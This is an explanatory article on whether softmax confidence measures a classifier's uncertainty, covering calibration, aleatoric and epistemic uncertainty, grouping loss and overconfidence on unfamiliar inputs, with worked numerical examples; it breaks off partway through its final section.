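# Is softmax confidence a measure of model uncertainty?

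## What a softmax output is and what critics say it lacks

Softmax confidence is the largest probability that a neural network assigns to any possible answer in a classification task. If a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits outputs 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit, its confidence is 0.67. This number requires no extra computation, almost every classifier produces one, and people commonly interpret it as a measure of how unsure the model is. Since 2015, critics in machine learning have called that interpretation a mistake. They argue that a softmax probability describes how outcomes vary, and that the network does not output a separate measure of how far that probability may be wrong. Defenders reply that softmax confidence works better in practice than one would expect from this objection.

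### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which may be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every entry positive, then divides by the sum of the exponentials, which makes the entries sum to one. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials sum to 11.11 and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

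| Class | Logit | Exponential | Softmax probability | Loss if this is the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| Rabbit | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three probabilities, so the output does not reflect the overall level of the scores.

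The last column shows the cross-entropy loss, which training tries to minimise. For one example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so a confident mistake gives a large loss. A probability of 0.01 on the correct class gives a loss of 4.61. On average, the loss also favours accurate probabilities. Suppose that among many photographs that look alike to the network, 70% show cats and the rest show dogs. If the network gives cat a probability of 0.7 every time, the average loss is 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for 0.5. The average loss is lowest at 0.7. Cross-entropy is therefore a proper scoring rule, which *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) defines as a measure whose expected value is best when the predicted distribution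 matches the true one. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) traces the pairing of softmax with cross-entropy to the late 1980s, and part of its original appeal was that people could interpret the outputs as probabilities.

That argument applies to averages over a whole population, but networks learn from finite samples. A network flexible enough to classify every training photograph correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits. Doubling the logits in the table to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of cat from 0.67 to 0.87 and cuts the loss on a cat photograph from 0.41 to 0.14, with no new information about cats. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, go further and say that training optimises for accurate outputs and not for calibrated probabilities. Their endnote softens this claim, since cross-entropy does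 discourage confident errors on the training data. It is fairer to say that training rewards correct probabilities but often fails to produce them.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies over all the cases that receive the same prediction. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that looks for disease in retinal scans, where eight in ten of the scans it scores at 80% should show disease. To check calibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The result is the expected calibration error. If 60% of predictions fall in a bin with a gap of 0.05 and 40% in a bin with a gap of 0.10, the error is 0.07. Temperature scaling, a common correction for miscalibration, divides every logit by one constant chosen on held-out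 data. A constant of 2 would lower the confidence in the table from 0.67 to 0.51 and leave the order of the classes unchanged.

Confidence is the probability of a single class, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all the classes. Entropy is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm, so it is zero when one class has probability 1 and greatest when all classes are equally probable. The example has an entropy of 0.83, and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. Because confidence and entropy are both computed from the same softmax output, an objection to using one as a measure of the model's uncertainty generally applies to the other.

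### Predicting uncertainty and quantifying it

The term "uncertainty estimation" is used for both predicting uncertainty, which means stating how outcomes vary, and quantifying it, which means stating how far off that prediction may be.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, uses a ruler to show that each new reading is as noisy as the ones before, because the noise comes from the act of measuring. Suppose repeated readings of a table's length have a variance of 100 square millimetres, which is a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. The variance of a single reading stays at 100 however many readings there are, but averaging more readings gives a better estimate of the table's length. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average is 100 divided by the number of readings, which is 10 after 10 readings and 0.1 after 1,000.

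The two uncertainties add up when we predict the next reading. Its variance around the estimated average is 110 after 10 readings and 100.1 after 1,000. The extra 990 readings therefore improve that prediction only a little, though they help a lot in judging whether the table will fit an alcove.

The second figure is also an estimate that rests on assumptions, as Valdenegro-Toro warns about averaging in general. If a worn ruler added 5 millimetres to every reading, the average of 1,000 readings would be 5 millimetres too high, but the formula would still give a variance of 0.1.

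A point prediction ("1,200 millimetres") gives neither number. Some networks have two outputs, a mean μ and a noise variance σ², and learn both by minimising log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ² over the observed values y. The second term penalises a small variance where errors are large, and the first penalises an unnecessarily large variance, so the variance output settles near the typical squared error. Such a network would output a variance of roughly 100 whether it was trained on 10 of the table readings or 1,000, so it gives the first number but not the second.

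Uncertainty is usually called aleatoric when it comes from chance or ambiguity in the outcome itself, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. Uncertainty about a coin flip is aleatoric, since even the best model of the coin yields only probabilities. Uncertainty about whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is epistemic for anyone who does not speak Swahili. Such a person might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the second.

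The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on which features the model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when each case has one measured feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. With only the first feature, no number of additional cases could remove the uncertainty caused by the overlap, but adding the second feature removes it.

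A classifier's softmax probabilities correspond to the noise variance in regression. A probability of 0.67 for cat is an estimate of how often photographs like this one show cats. The actual frequency is the true probability, which normally nobody observes. The epistemic variance is how widely the true probability scatters around the predicted one, given what the model can tell apart. Harris and colleagues write that a mean and a variance from one network capture only aleatoric uncertainty, because they rest on a single estimate of the network's parameters, and that class probabilities from one network have the same limit.

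Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a digit classifier whose top probability is only 0.3, which looks like uncertainty. But if ten separately trained networks all give 0.3 for the same digit, there is reason to think that 0.3 is about right, so there is little uncertainty about the probability even though the outcome is very uncertain. This agreement is evidence rather than proof, since the networks can share an error, but a single network's output does not provide that evidence.

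### The criticism and its variants

Later critics most often repeat Gal and Ghahramani's sentence that the softmax output is "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". It comes from *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016), which first circulated in June 2015 and adds that a model can be uncertain even when its softmax output is high. By confidence, they meant certainty about which function the training data support, not the largest softmax probability.

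They illustrated the point with a sketch of an idealised two-class problem in one dimension. The training data lie in a strip in the middle. Many curves fit the data there, but they fan out outside the strip. A single fitted curve keeps rising past the edge, so the softmax gives a probability of 1 at a point far from the data. Passing all the curves through the softmax gives a broad band of probabilities at the same point. (The paper proposed a way to get such a fan with little extra computation, by switching off random parts of the network at prediction time.) The sketch shows that softmax can fail like this, but not how often deep networks do so on real images.

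The criticism spread quickly, often in nearly the same words. Pearce and colleagues collected ten quotations from academic papers, one of them from Pearce's own doctoral thesis, and two from talks. Among them are the claim that softmax entropy is "inherently inappropriate" for capturing epistemic uncertainty and a speaker's remark that softmax tells you nothing about model uncertainty. The list documented a belief that they then examined, because softmax confidence kept doing moderately well at picking out unfamiliar images. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues reprinted the ten quotations from papers in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (February 2026) and added four from later papers. They wanted a better signal than softmax for how large each set should be in conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of containing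 the right one.

These statements make at least three different claims, although they look like a consensus when read together. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others.

Some critics say that softmax probabilities are badly calibrated. This criticism concerns ordinary inputs, anyone with labelled test data can check it, and temperature scaling often largely fixes the problem. Akhavan Attar and colleagues separate it from the other criticisms because, they argue, rescaling can improve calibration on familiar data without addressing epistemic uncertainty. One of their illustrations is a pair of images that a trained network scored with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network ranked the true class top for the first image and 27th for the second. The pair is weak evidence of miscalibration, since a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on two in every thousand predictions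 made at 0.998. The two images differed in the level of their logits, which softmax discards. The logarithm of the summed exponentials was 32.49 for the first image and 14.08 for the second.

Other critics, including Gal and Ghahramani in their sketch, say that softmax fails on inputs unlike the training data. Rudner and Toner imagine a postcode reader faced with a squashed bug on the page. Fakour and colleagues suppose that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs outputs 0.15 and 0.85 for a cactus. Both blame the rule that the probabilities must sum to one, which leaves no room for "none of the above". But that rule does not force the confidence to be high. A cat-and-dog classifier can output 0.5 and 0.5 for a cactus, and whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

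If it did, it would face the third claim, that softmax mixes the two kinds of uncertainty in one number. An output of 0.5 and 0.5 might come from a blurred animal that could be either, which is aleatoric, or from the cactus, which is epistemic. Fakour and colleagues add a photograph that clearly shows both a cat and a dog, though the problem there is a labelling scheme that allows only one answer per picture. The critics disagree about what the mixture contains. According to some of the quoted papers, softmax reliably captures aleatoric uncertainty and nothing else, while according to another it reflects the total of both. Pearce and colleagues accept that the two cannot be separated using softmax entropy, and point out that if epistemic uncertainty cannot be read off the number, neither can aleatoric uncertainty.

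It seems more accurate to say that softmax output reflects total uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro describes a classifier trained on 100 dogs and a single cat, which gives cats very low probabilities until more cat pictures are added to the training set. Because a lack of data changes the softmax output here, the strongest claims, that softmax carries no information about the model's ignorance, go too far. But the output doesn't show what caused the change, so researchers who want that information compute it separately. For example, *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) lists the top softmax probability as one score and the variance of the probabilities across repeated randomised runs as another, and treats the variance as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

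Of the three claims, only the third would still apply to a perfectly calibrated classifier that received only familiar inputs. Photographs that all receive 0.67 for cat can have different true probabilities of showing a cat, and the softmax output does not indicate how much those probabilities vary.

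## Why one probability cannot show how far off it may be

A weather forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. The same forecaster might estimate a 20% chance for another day from so little data that the figure is close to a guess. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow this example to distinguish a probability from the uncertainty about it. For a yes/no question, simple algebra shows how much of the uncertainty one can recover from the probability alone.

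### The variance identity

Let Y be 1 if a photograph shows a cat and 0 if it does not, and let p be the true probability that Y is 1. We do not observe p, so we give it a distribution with mean m. The algebra is the same whether this distribution describes someone's belief about a single case or real differences among many cases that receive the same prediction.

The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Since Y is always 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, so both have mean m. The variance of Y is therefore m − m², or m(1 − m).

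If we knew p, the variance of Y would be p(1 − p). Averaged over the possible values of p, this comes to m − E[p²], where E stands for the mean. Since Var(p) = E[p²] − m², the average also equals m − m² − Var(p). Moving Var(p) to the other side gives

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome. E[p(1 − p)] is the aleatoric part, which would remain even if we knew p, and Var(p) is the epistemic part, which would disappear. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023) derives the same equation from the law of total variance, which splits a variance into a part within groups and a part between them.

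The left side depends on m alone. A forecast of m therefore determines the sum of the two terms on the right, but not how that sum divides between them.

### Three coins with the same forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives each of three coins a 0.5 probability of heads. The forecaster knows that the first coin is fair. The second has an unknown bias, and its probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The third has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances of each.

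For the coin of unknown bias, the mean of p² is 1/3, so the epistemic variance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and the aleatoric variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The other two coins need no calculation. In each pair in the table, the first number is the aleatoric variance and the second is the epistemic variance.

| Coin | Possible values of p | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
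| Fair | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 0.5 + 0 |
| Unknown bias | 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.167 + 0.083 | 0.72 + 0.28 | 0.25 + 0.25 |
| Trick coin | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 + 0.25 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0.5 |

The total variance is 0.25 for every coin, but it can be split between aleatoric and epistemic variance in any proportion. If p is either 0.5 − d or 0.5 + d with equal probability, the epistemic variance is d² and the aleatoric variance is 0.25 − d². As d grows from 0 to 0.5, the variance goes from entirely aleatoric to entirely epistemic. Telling these cases apart takes at least a second flip of the same coin, which is the idea behind "Learning the missing variance from repeated labels".

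*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) describes the same problem in a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone on an X-ray will need a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, like the fair coin, and then no better model could improve on 50%. Or, as with the trick coin, the scan may contain enough information to determine the answer, but the model fails to distinguish between the two diagnoses. A better model would then give a clear answer.

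### The same split in entropy and in confidence

The other columns of the table come from using other measures of uncertainty. For a yes/no outcome, entropy reduces to H(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m). With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1. The entropy version of the identity is

H(m) = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p ‖ m)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p log(p/m) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − m)). It is the average extra cross-entropy loss from forecasting m when the true probability is p. The identity follows from expanding the divergence and averaging over p. The terms in log p and log(1 − p) add up to −E[H(p)], and since the mean of p is m, the remaining terms add up to H(m). The last term of the identity is also called the mutual information between the outcome and p.

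Variance and entropy belong to a larger family of uncertainty measures. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) defines total uncertainty as the expected loss from forecasting m. Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected loss if the forecaster learns p first, and epistemic uncertainty is the reduction in expected loss from learning p. Using squared error as the loss gives the variance identity, and using cross-entropy gives the entropy identity.

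Confidence belongs to the same family. If the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the total uncertainty is one minus the confidence, and the last column of the table shows how it splits. For the coin of unknown bias, a person who learned p would guess the likelier side and be wrong a quarter of the time on average, compared with half the time for someone who hadn't learned it. One weakness of this version, which Hofman and colleagues point out, is that its epistemic part is zero whenever every plausible p favours the same class, even if p could be anywhere between 0.51 and 1.

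*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) shows that under any strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error or cross-entropy, spreading out the plausible values of p without changing their mean never lowers epistemic uncertainty. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise it. Epistemic uncertainty is zero only when a single value of p remains, so it can rise from zero to its maximum while the forecast stays the same.

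Variance and entropy can give different measures of ignorance. Sale and colleagues compare a probability p that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 with one that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0. The epistemic variance is 0.013 in both cases, while the mutual information rises from 0.04 to 0.07 bits. They count this against entropy because the range of ignorance is equally wide. But under logarithmic loss, the gap between 0.98 and 1.00 matters much more than the gap between 0.50 and 0.52, so entropy is the relevant measure there. In their image experiments, discarding the least certain predictions raised accuracy along nearly the same curve with either measure.

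### What training on single labels rewards

A network might still learn to report Var(p) if training rewarded it for doing so. Suppose that it outputs a probability q for an input whose true probability is p. Its expected cross-entropy loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This expression is linear in p, so averaging it over uncertain values of p replaces p with m. The derivative of the average with respect to q is −m/q + (1 − m)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = m. Neither the average nor its derivative contains Var(p). For all three coins, the best output is 0.5 and the lowest average loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.69.

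Adding another output for the epistemic variance would not help. The loss does not contain that output, so training would give it no gradient, and its value would be arbitrary, set by the starting weights and whatever the shared layers learned for other reasons. A regression network can learn a noise variance alongside its mean because continuous outcomes can have the same mean but different variances, whereas the mean of a yes/no outcome already determines its variance.

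The problem is in the data as well as the loss function. Suppose a model cannot tell 1,000 different X-rays apart, and each has one doctor's verdict. If all the scans are ambiguous, about 500 verdicts will be "cast". If half the scans clearly need a cast and half clearly do not, about 500 will again be "cast", with no pattern the model could pick up. As Ahdritz and colleagues observe, single labels look the same in both situations, so no loss function could recover the difference from them.

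With further assumptions, one can estimate how far off a probability is. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues write in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) that, with one label per input, it is generally impossible to tell how close a model's probabilities are to the true ones without assuming something about the true ones. A common assumption is that similar inputs have similar true probabilities, so they can be treated as rough repeats of the same input. Methods that compare many models rely on assumptions of this kind, and their estimates are reliable only if the assumptions hold.

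Collecting more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives an example in which every training input is of one type and has a label set by a fair coin flip. The model must then predict the label of an input of a second type, which a hidden coin toss settled before training. The model has one bit of uncertainty about this label, all of it epistemic. A million more examples of the first type would not reduce it, but one labelled example of the second type would remove it. The usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce is therefore true only for the right kind of data.

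### Grouping loss in calibrated models

Even a calibrated probability describes only an average. A calibrated 0.6 means that 60% of the cases given that score turn out positive. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer-risk classifier that assigns 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. Within that group, one set of patients might all have cancer while only 20% of the rest do.

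The two sets must be the same size for the average to be 60%. Half the patients then have a true probability of 1 and the other half 0.2, so each is 0.4 away from the forecast. The epistemic variance is 0.4² = 0.16, and the aleatoric variance is the average of 0 and 0.2 × 0.8, which is 0.08. They add up to 0.24, which equals 0.6 × 0.4, in line with the identity. A classifier that gave 0.6 to patients who all had a true risk of 60% would have the same calibration and the same total variance, but its epistemic variance would be zero.

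The name for this kind of error is grouping loss, because the model has put cases with different true probabilities into one group. Under a proper scoring rule, a classifier's expected loss is the sum of three terms:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

With squared error, the grouping loss among cases with the same score is the variance of their true probabilities, which is the epistemic variance from the identity. In the cancer example, the terms are 0, 0.16 and 0.08. A low total does not show which term is largest. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that a classifier with a Brier score (the average squared error of its probabilities) of 0.15 might have the best possible probabilities, or poor ones on a task where a perfect model would score close to 0.

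Temperature scaling and similar corrections cannot reduce grouping loss because they replace one score with another, so every patient who had 0.6 receives the same new number. High accuracy does not rule out grouping loss either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated classifier that only ever outputs 0.2 or 0.7. Its scores always fall on the correct side of the decision threshold, so it has the best achievable accuracy, but its score differs from the true probability for every input. This is possible because, as Johnson and colleagues define calibration, a model may ignore any part of its input and still be calibrated, as long as its forecast matches the average over the cases it no longer distinguishes. For example, a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every morning would be perfectly calibrated.

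Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to measure part of the grouping loss in real networks. They took cases with similar scores, divided them into regions according to the network's internal features, and compared how often the outcome occurred in each region. For example, if a score of 0.7 covers two equally large regions with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. It may be larger, since the true probabilities can also vary within a region.

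They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss, and it remained after recalibration. The regions seemed to differ in how realistic the pictures were. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the method detected little or no grouping loss. A text classifier that they fine-tuned on five question topics had grouping loss on five new topics, but they found no evidence of it on the original five.

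Because the method gives only a lower bound on the error, failing to detect error is weaker evidence than detecting it. Still, the result is encouraging for people who rely on softmax probabilities for familiar inputs, and it suggests that the error grows when the inputs change.

### What a calibrated confidence does reveal

The identity also shows that confidence carries some information about the epistemic variance. Because the aleatoric term E[p(1 − p)] cannot be negative, Var(p) cannot exceed m(1 − m). In a calibrated model, m is the reported probability, so the reported probability limits how widely the true probabilities can scatter around it.

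| Calibrated confidence | Largest possible epistemic variance | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

A calibrated confidence of 0.5 barely limits how far off it may be, since no probability is more than 0.5 away from it. The limit is much tighter at 0.99. At most 2% of the cases with that calibrated confidence can have a true probability of 0.5 or less, because a larger share would pull their average true probability below 0.99. The inputs with the highest calibrated confidence must therefore have a small epistemic variance on average.

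The limit is less reassuring where rare errors do serious harm. With an average error rate of 0.01, the standard deviation reaches about 0.1, ten times that rate, when one case in a hundred is certain to be wrong and the other 99 are certain to be right. All 100 cases get the same score, so the score cannot be used to identify the wrong one.

The epistemic variance reaches the limit when the input fully determines the outcome, as with the trick coin. Every p is then 0 or 1, so the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic variance equals m(1 − m). This supports using plain confidence, because many classification tasks come close to this condition. A clear photograph, for example, either shows a cat or does not, and a calibrated confidence of 0.67 in such a task means that the epistemic variance is about 0.22. But we need outside knowledge of the task to know that the condition holds.

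The limit m(1 − m), where m is the predicted probability of a class, can be far above the actual variance. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) shows that any variance between zero and the limit is possible. Johnson and colleagues measured the gap on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, using the share of people who chose a label as an estimate of its true probability. They computed m(1 − m) from an ordinary network's probabilities and added up the results over the classes to estimate epistemic variance. This estimate averaged 0.142, about twice the actual squared error of the probabilities, which averaged 0.065. On a harder version of the task, with extra classes and scrambled pixels, the estimate averaged 0.682, about four times the actual error of 0.161.

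All of this depends on calibration, because m in the identity is the mean of the true probabilities, not the network's score. Suppose a network gives 0.99 to a set of cases of which only 70% turn out positive. The epistemic variance can then be as high as 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, about twenty times the limit calculated from the score. The score also differs from the mean true probability by 0.29, which adds 0.29² = 0.084 to the average squared distance between the score and the true probability. The total can be as high as 0.21 + 0.084 ≈ 0.29, so the typical error can reach 0.54.

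The limit means little if scaling up the logits can change it. In the earlier example, doubling the logits raised the probability of cat from 0.67 to 0.87, which would lower the apparent limit from 0.22 to 0.11. For familiar inputs, we can measure how often cases with a given score turn out positive and use that frequency, c, in place of the score. The variance of the true probabilities among those cases can't exceed c(1 − c), however bad the original scores were. For inputs unlike any in the labelled data, we can't measure this frequency, so the limit no longer applies.

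### More than two classes

With several classes, Sale and colleagues (2023) split the prediction into one yes/no question per class. For the photograph from the first section, the questions are cat or not, dog or not, and rabbit or not. The variance identity holds for each question, and summing each of its terms over the classes gives measures for the whole prediction. The total is the sum of m_k(1 − m_k), which equals one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is about 0.49.

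Suppose that half of the photographs with this prediction have true probabilities of 0.91 for cat, 0 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit, and the other half 0.43, 0.48 and 0.09. The averages match the prediction. The epistemic variance is 0.058 for cat, 0.058 for dog and zero for rabbit, so 0.12 of the total of 0.49 is epistemic. The model gives the same prediction to two kinds of photograph that differ in how dog-like they are, but its probability for rabbit is correct in both. A single figure for the whole prediction would not show that the error is limited to cat and dog.

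Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, give a medical example, with epistemic variances estimated from several separately trained networks. For one scan of a patient with tumours, the estimate was negligible for melanoma but high for lung cancer and lymphoma. They suggest that a doctor could then label more cases of only lung cancer and lymphoma, saving the time that melanoma cases would have taken. The example uses a single image, and its true variances are unknown. The 2023 paper also lets each class have its own weight in the sum, so that uncertainty about a dangerous or expensive diagnosis counts for more.

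With more than two classes, confidence no longer fixes even the total uncertainty, as measured by entropy. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) derives the range of entropy possible at a given confidence. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.6, for example, the entropy is 0.97 bits if the other 0.4 is all on one class and 2.24 bits if it is spread evenly over the other nine.

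Entropy does not solve the problem either, as *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) shows in a simulation with three classes. Entropy was at its maximum both at a point equally far from the three class centres, where the three classes were almost equally likely, and at another point where the label was completely determined and all the uncertainty came from the model.

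The upper limit also applies to each class separately, but only if the probabilities for that class are calibrated. The usual test, expected calibration error, checks only the confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2022) warn that a model can pass this test while its smaller probabilities are wrong. Suppose a network passes it and gives 0.67 to cat and 0.24 to dog. The variance of the chance that its answer is right is then at most 0.22, but there is no limit on how far off the 0.24 may be.

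## Softmax confidence on inputs unlike the training data

A network that classifies handwritten digits also outputs ten probabilities for a picture of a shoe. A shoe is not a digit, so these probabilities have no frequency of correct answers to match, and the upper limit that calibration places on the epistemic variance does not apply. Confidence could still serve as a warning if it dropped on such inputs. Mathematical results show that in a common type of network, confidence rises towards certainty as an input moves far enough from the training data, which seems to conflict with experiments where confidence usually falls on collections of unfamiliar images.

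### Why scaling up an input raises confidence

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Between layers of these units, the network multiplies its numbers by weights and adds constants. For any given input, some units pass on their number and the rest output zero. As long as this on-off pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to one linear formula for the logits,

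z = Vx + a

where x is the input, V is a table of weights with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. A network with finitely many units has finitely many patterns, and each pattern holds in one region of the space of inputs. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.

Multiplying x by a growing factor α moves the input away from zero in a straight line. Because each region is convex, the line cannot leave a region and return to it later. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on the logits are αVx + a. The vector a stays fixed, while the gaps between the entries of αVx grow in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the largest probability approaches 1. If Vx is 2, 1 and 0, as in the cat, dog and rabbit example, and a is zero,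 the confidence rises quickly.

| Scaling factor α | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 |

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that softmax confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled up, provided that no two rows of V are identical. Identical rows would keep the gap between two classes' logits constant, but ordinary training is very unlikely to produce them. The exceptions are inputs for which two classes tie exactly. Temperature scaling only delays the rise in confidence. With a temperature of 2, the input in the table reaches 0.993 when scaled by 10 instead of 5.

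Softmax gives high confidence far from the training data because of the layers before it. Hein and colleagues showed this with a different design, a radial basis function network, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from all of those points, every function shrinks to zero, the logits become equal, and softmax gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K.

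The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, whereas the pixels of an image have a minimum and a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of random noise and multiplied them until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Most of the resulting images had pixels outside the permitted range, so they moved those pixels back into it. At least 98.7% of the corrected images still received a confidence above 95%. Limits on brightness therefore don't remove the problem, although these images came from a search for high confidence and would not occur by chance.

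### Extreme values in a single feature

Data from hospital records or sensors often has no natural maximum, and a single faulty entry can be enough to make an input unlike the training data. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) let one input feature grow without limit while the others stay fixed. A ReLU network is linear, up to a constant, within each of many regions of the input space, and the growing input eventually stays in one of them. If the weights that map inputs to class scores in that region are all nonzero, the softmax confidence converges to a fixed value. If the weights on the growing feature also differ from class to class, that value is 1.

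Their theorem also covers methods that compare several networks. As an input moves farther from the training data, the entropy of the averaged probability, the variance among the networks and the mutual information all settle at fixed values. Beyond a certain distance, these scores no longer reflect how unusual the input is.

A fixed uncertainty score can still be high. Suppose that five networks each give one class a probability of almost 1. If all five favor the same class, every uncertainty score falls to almost zero, as it would for a clear, familiar input. If three favor one class and two favor another, the averaged probability of the first class is about 0.6 and the mutual information stays at about 0.97 bits, which is a strong warning however far the input is from the training data. The theorem does not determine which of these happens.

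On two-dimensional synthetic data, Ulmer and Cinà found wide areas of constant uncertainty for a single network, random dropout and an ordinary ensemble. The pattern was much weaker for an ensemble trained to make its members differ. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the result extends to categorical data and to networks with the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Transformers also fall outside both theorems, because their attention layers multiply features together and so are not piecewise linear.

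### Measuring how well confidence picks out unfamiliar images

The theorems describe what happens as inputs move without limit away from the training data, but most tests use ordinary images from a different collection. Researchers mix these unfamiliar images with familiar ones and check whether confidence separates the two groups. They usually measure this with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar images with confidence above a threshold against the share of unfamiliar images above it, for every possible threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one.

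Suppose three familiar images have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.90 and 0.60. The familiar image has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A score that carries no information about familiarity has an AUROC of 50% on average, and a perfect one has 100%.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar images and still have a high AUROC. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test photographs and 0.80 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, none of which belongs to any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The AUROC was 85%, but a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

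Pearce and colleagues collected published results and found that softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99% across datasets and architectures. Methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty usually added only 1 to 5 points. In one comparison of CIFAR-10 with house numbers, softmax scored 90.6% and an ensemble 93.3%. These results suggest that softmax confidence carries some information about epistemic uncertainty. They do not show that it measures epistemic variance, since a score can rank images well without indicating how far off any probability is.

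### Why confidence falls on unfamiliar images

Pearce and colleagues attribute the success of softmax to two effects of ordinary training, which are easiest to see in the last layer. This layer receives a list of features, h, and compares it with a weight vector for each class, w_k. Leaving out a small constant, the logit is

z_k = |w_k| |h| cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors. The logit for cat is therefore large when the feature vector is long and points in the cat direction.

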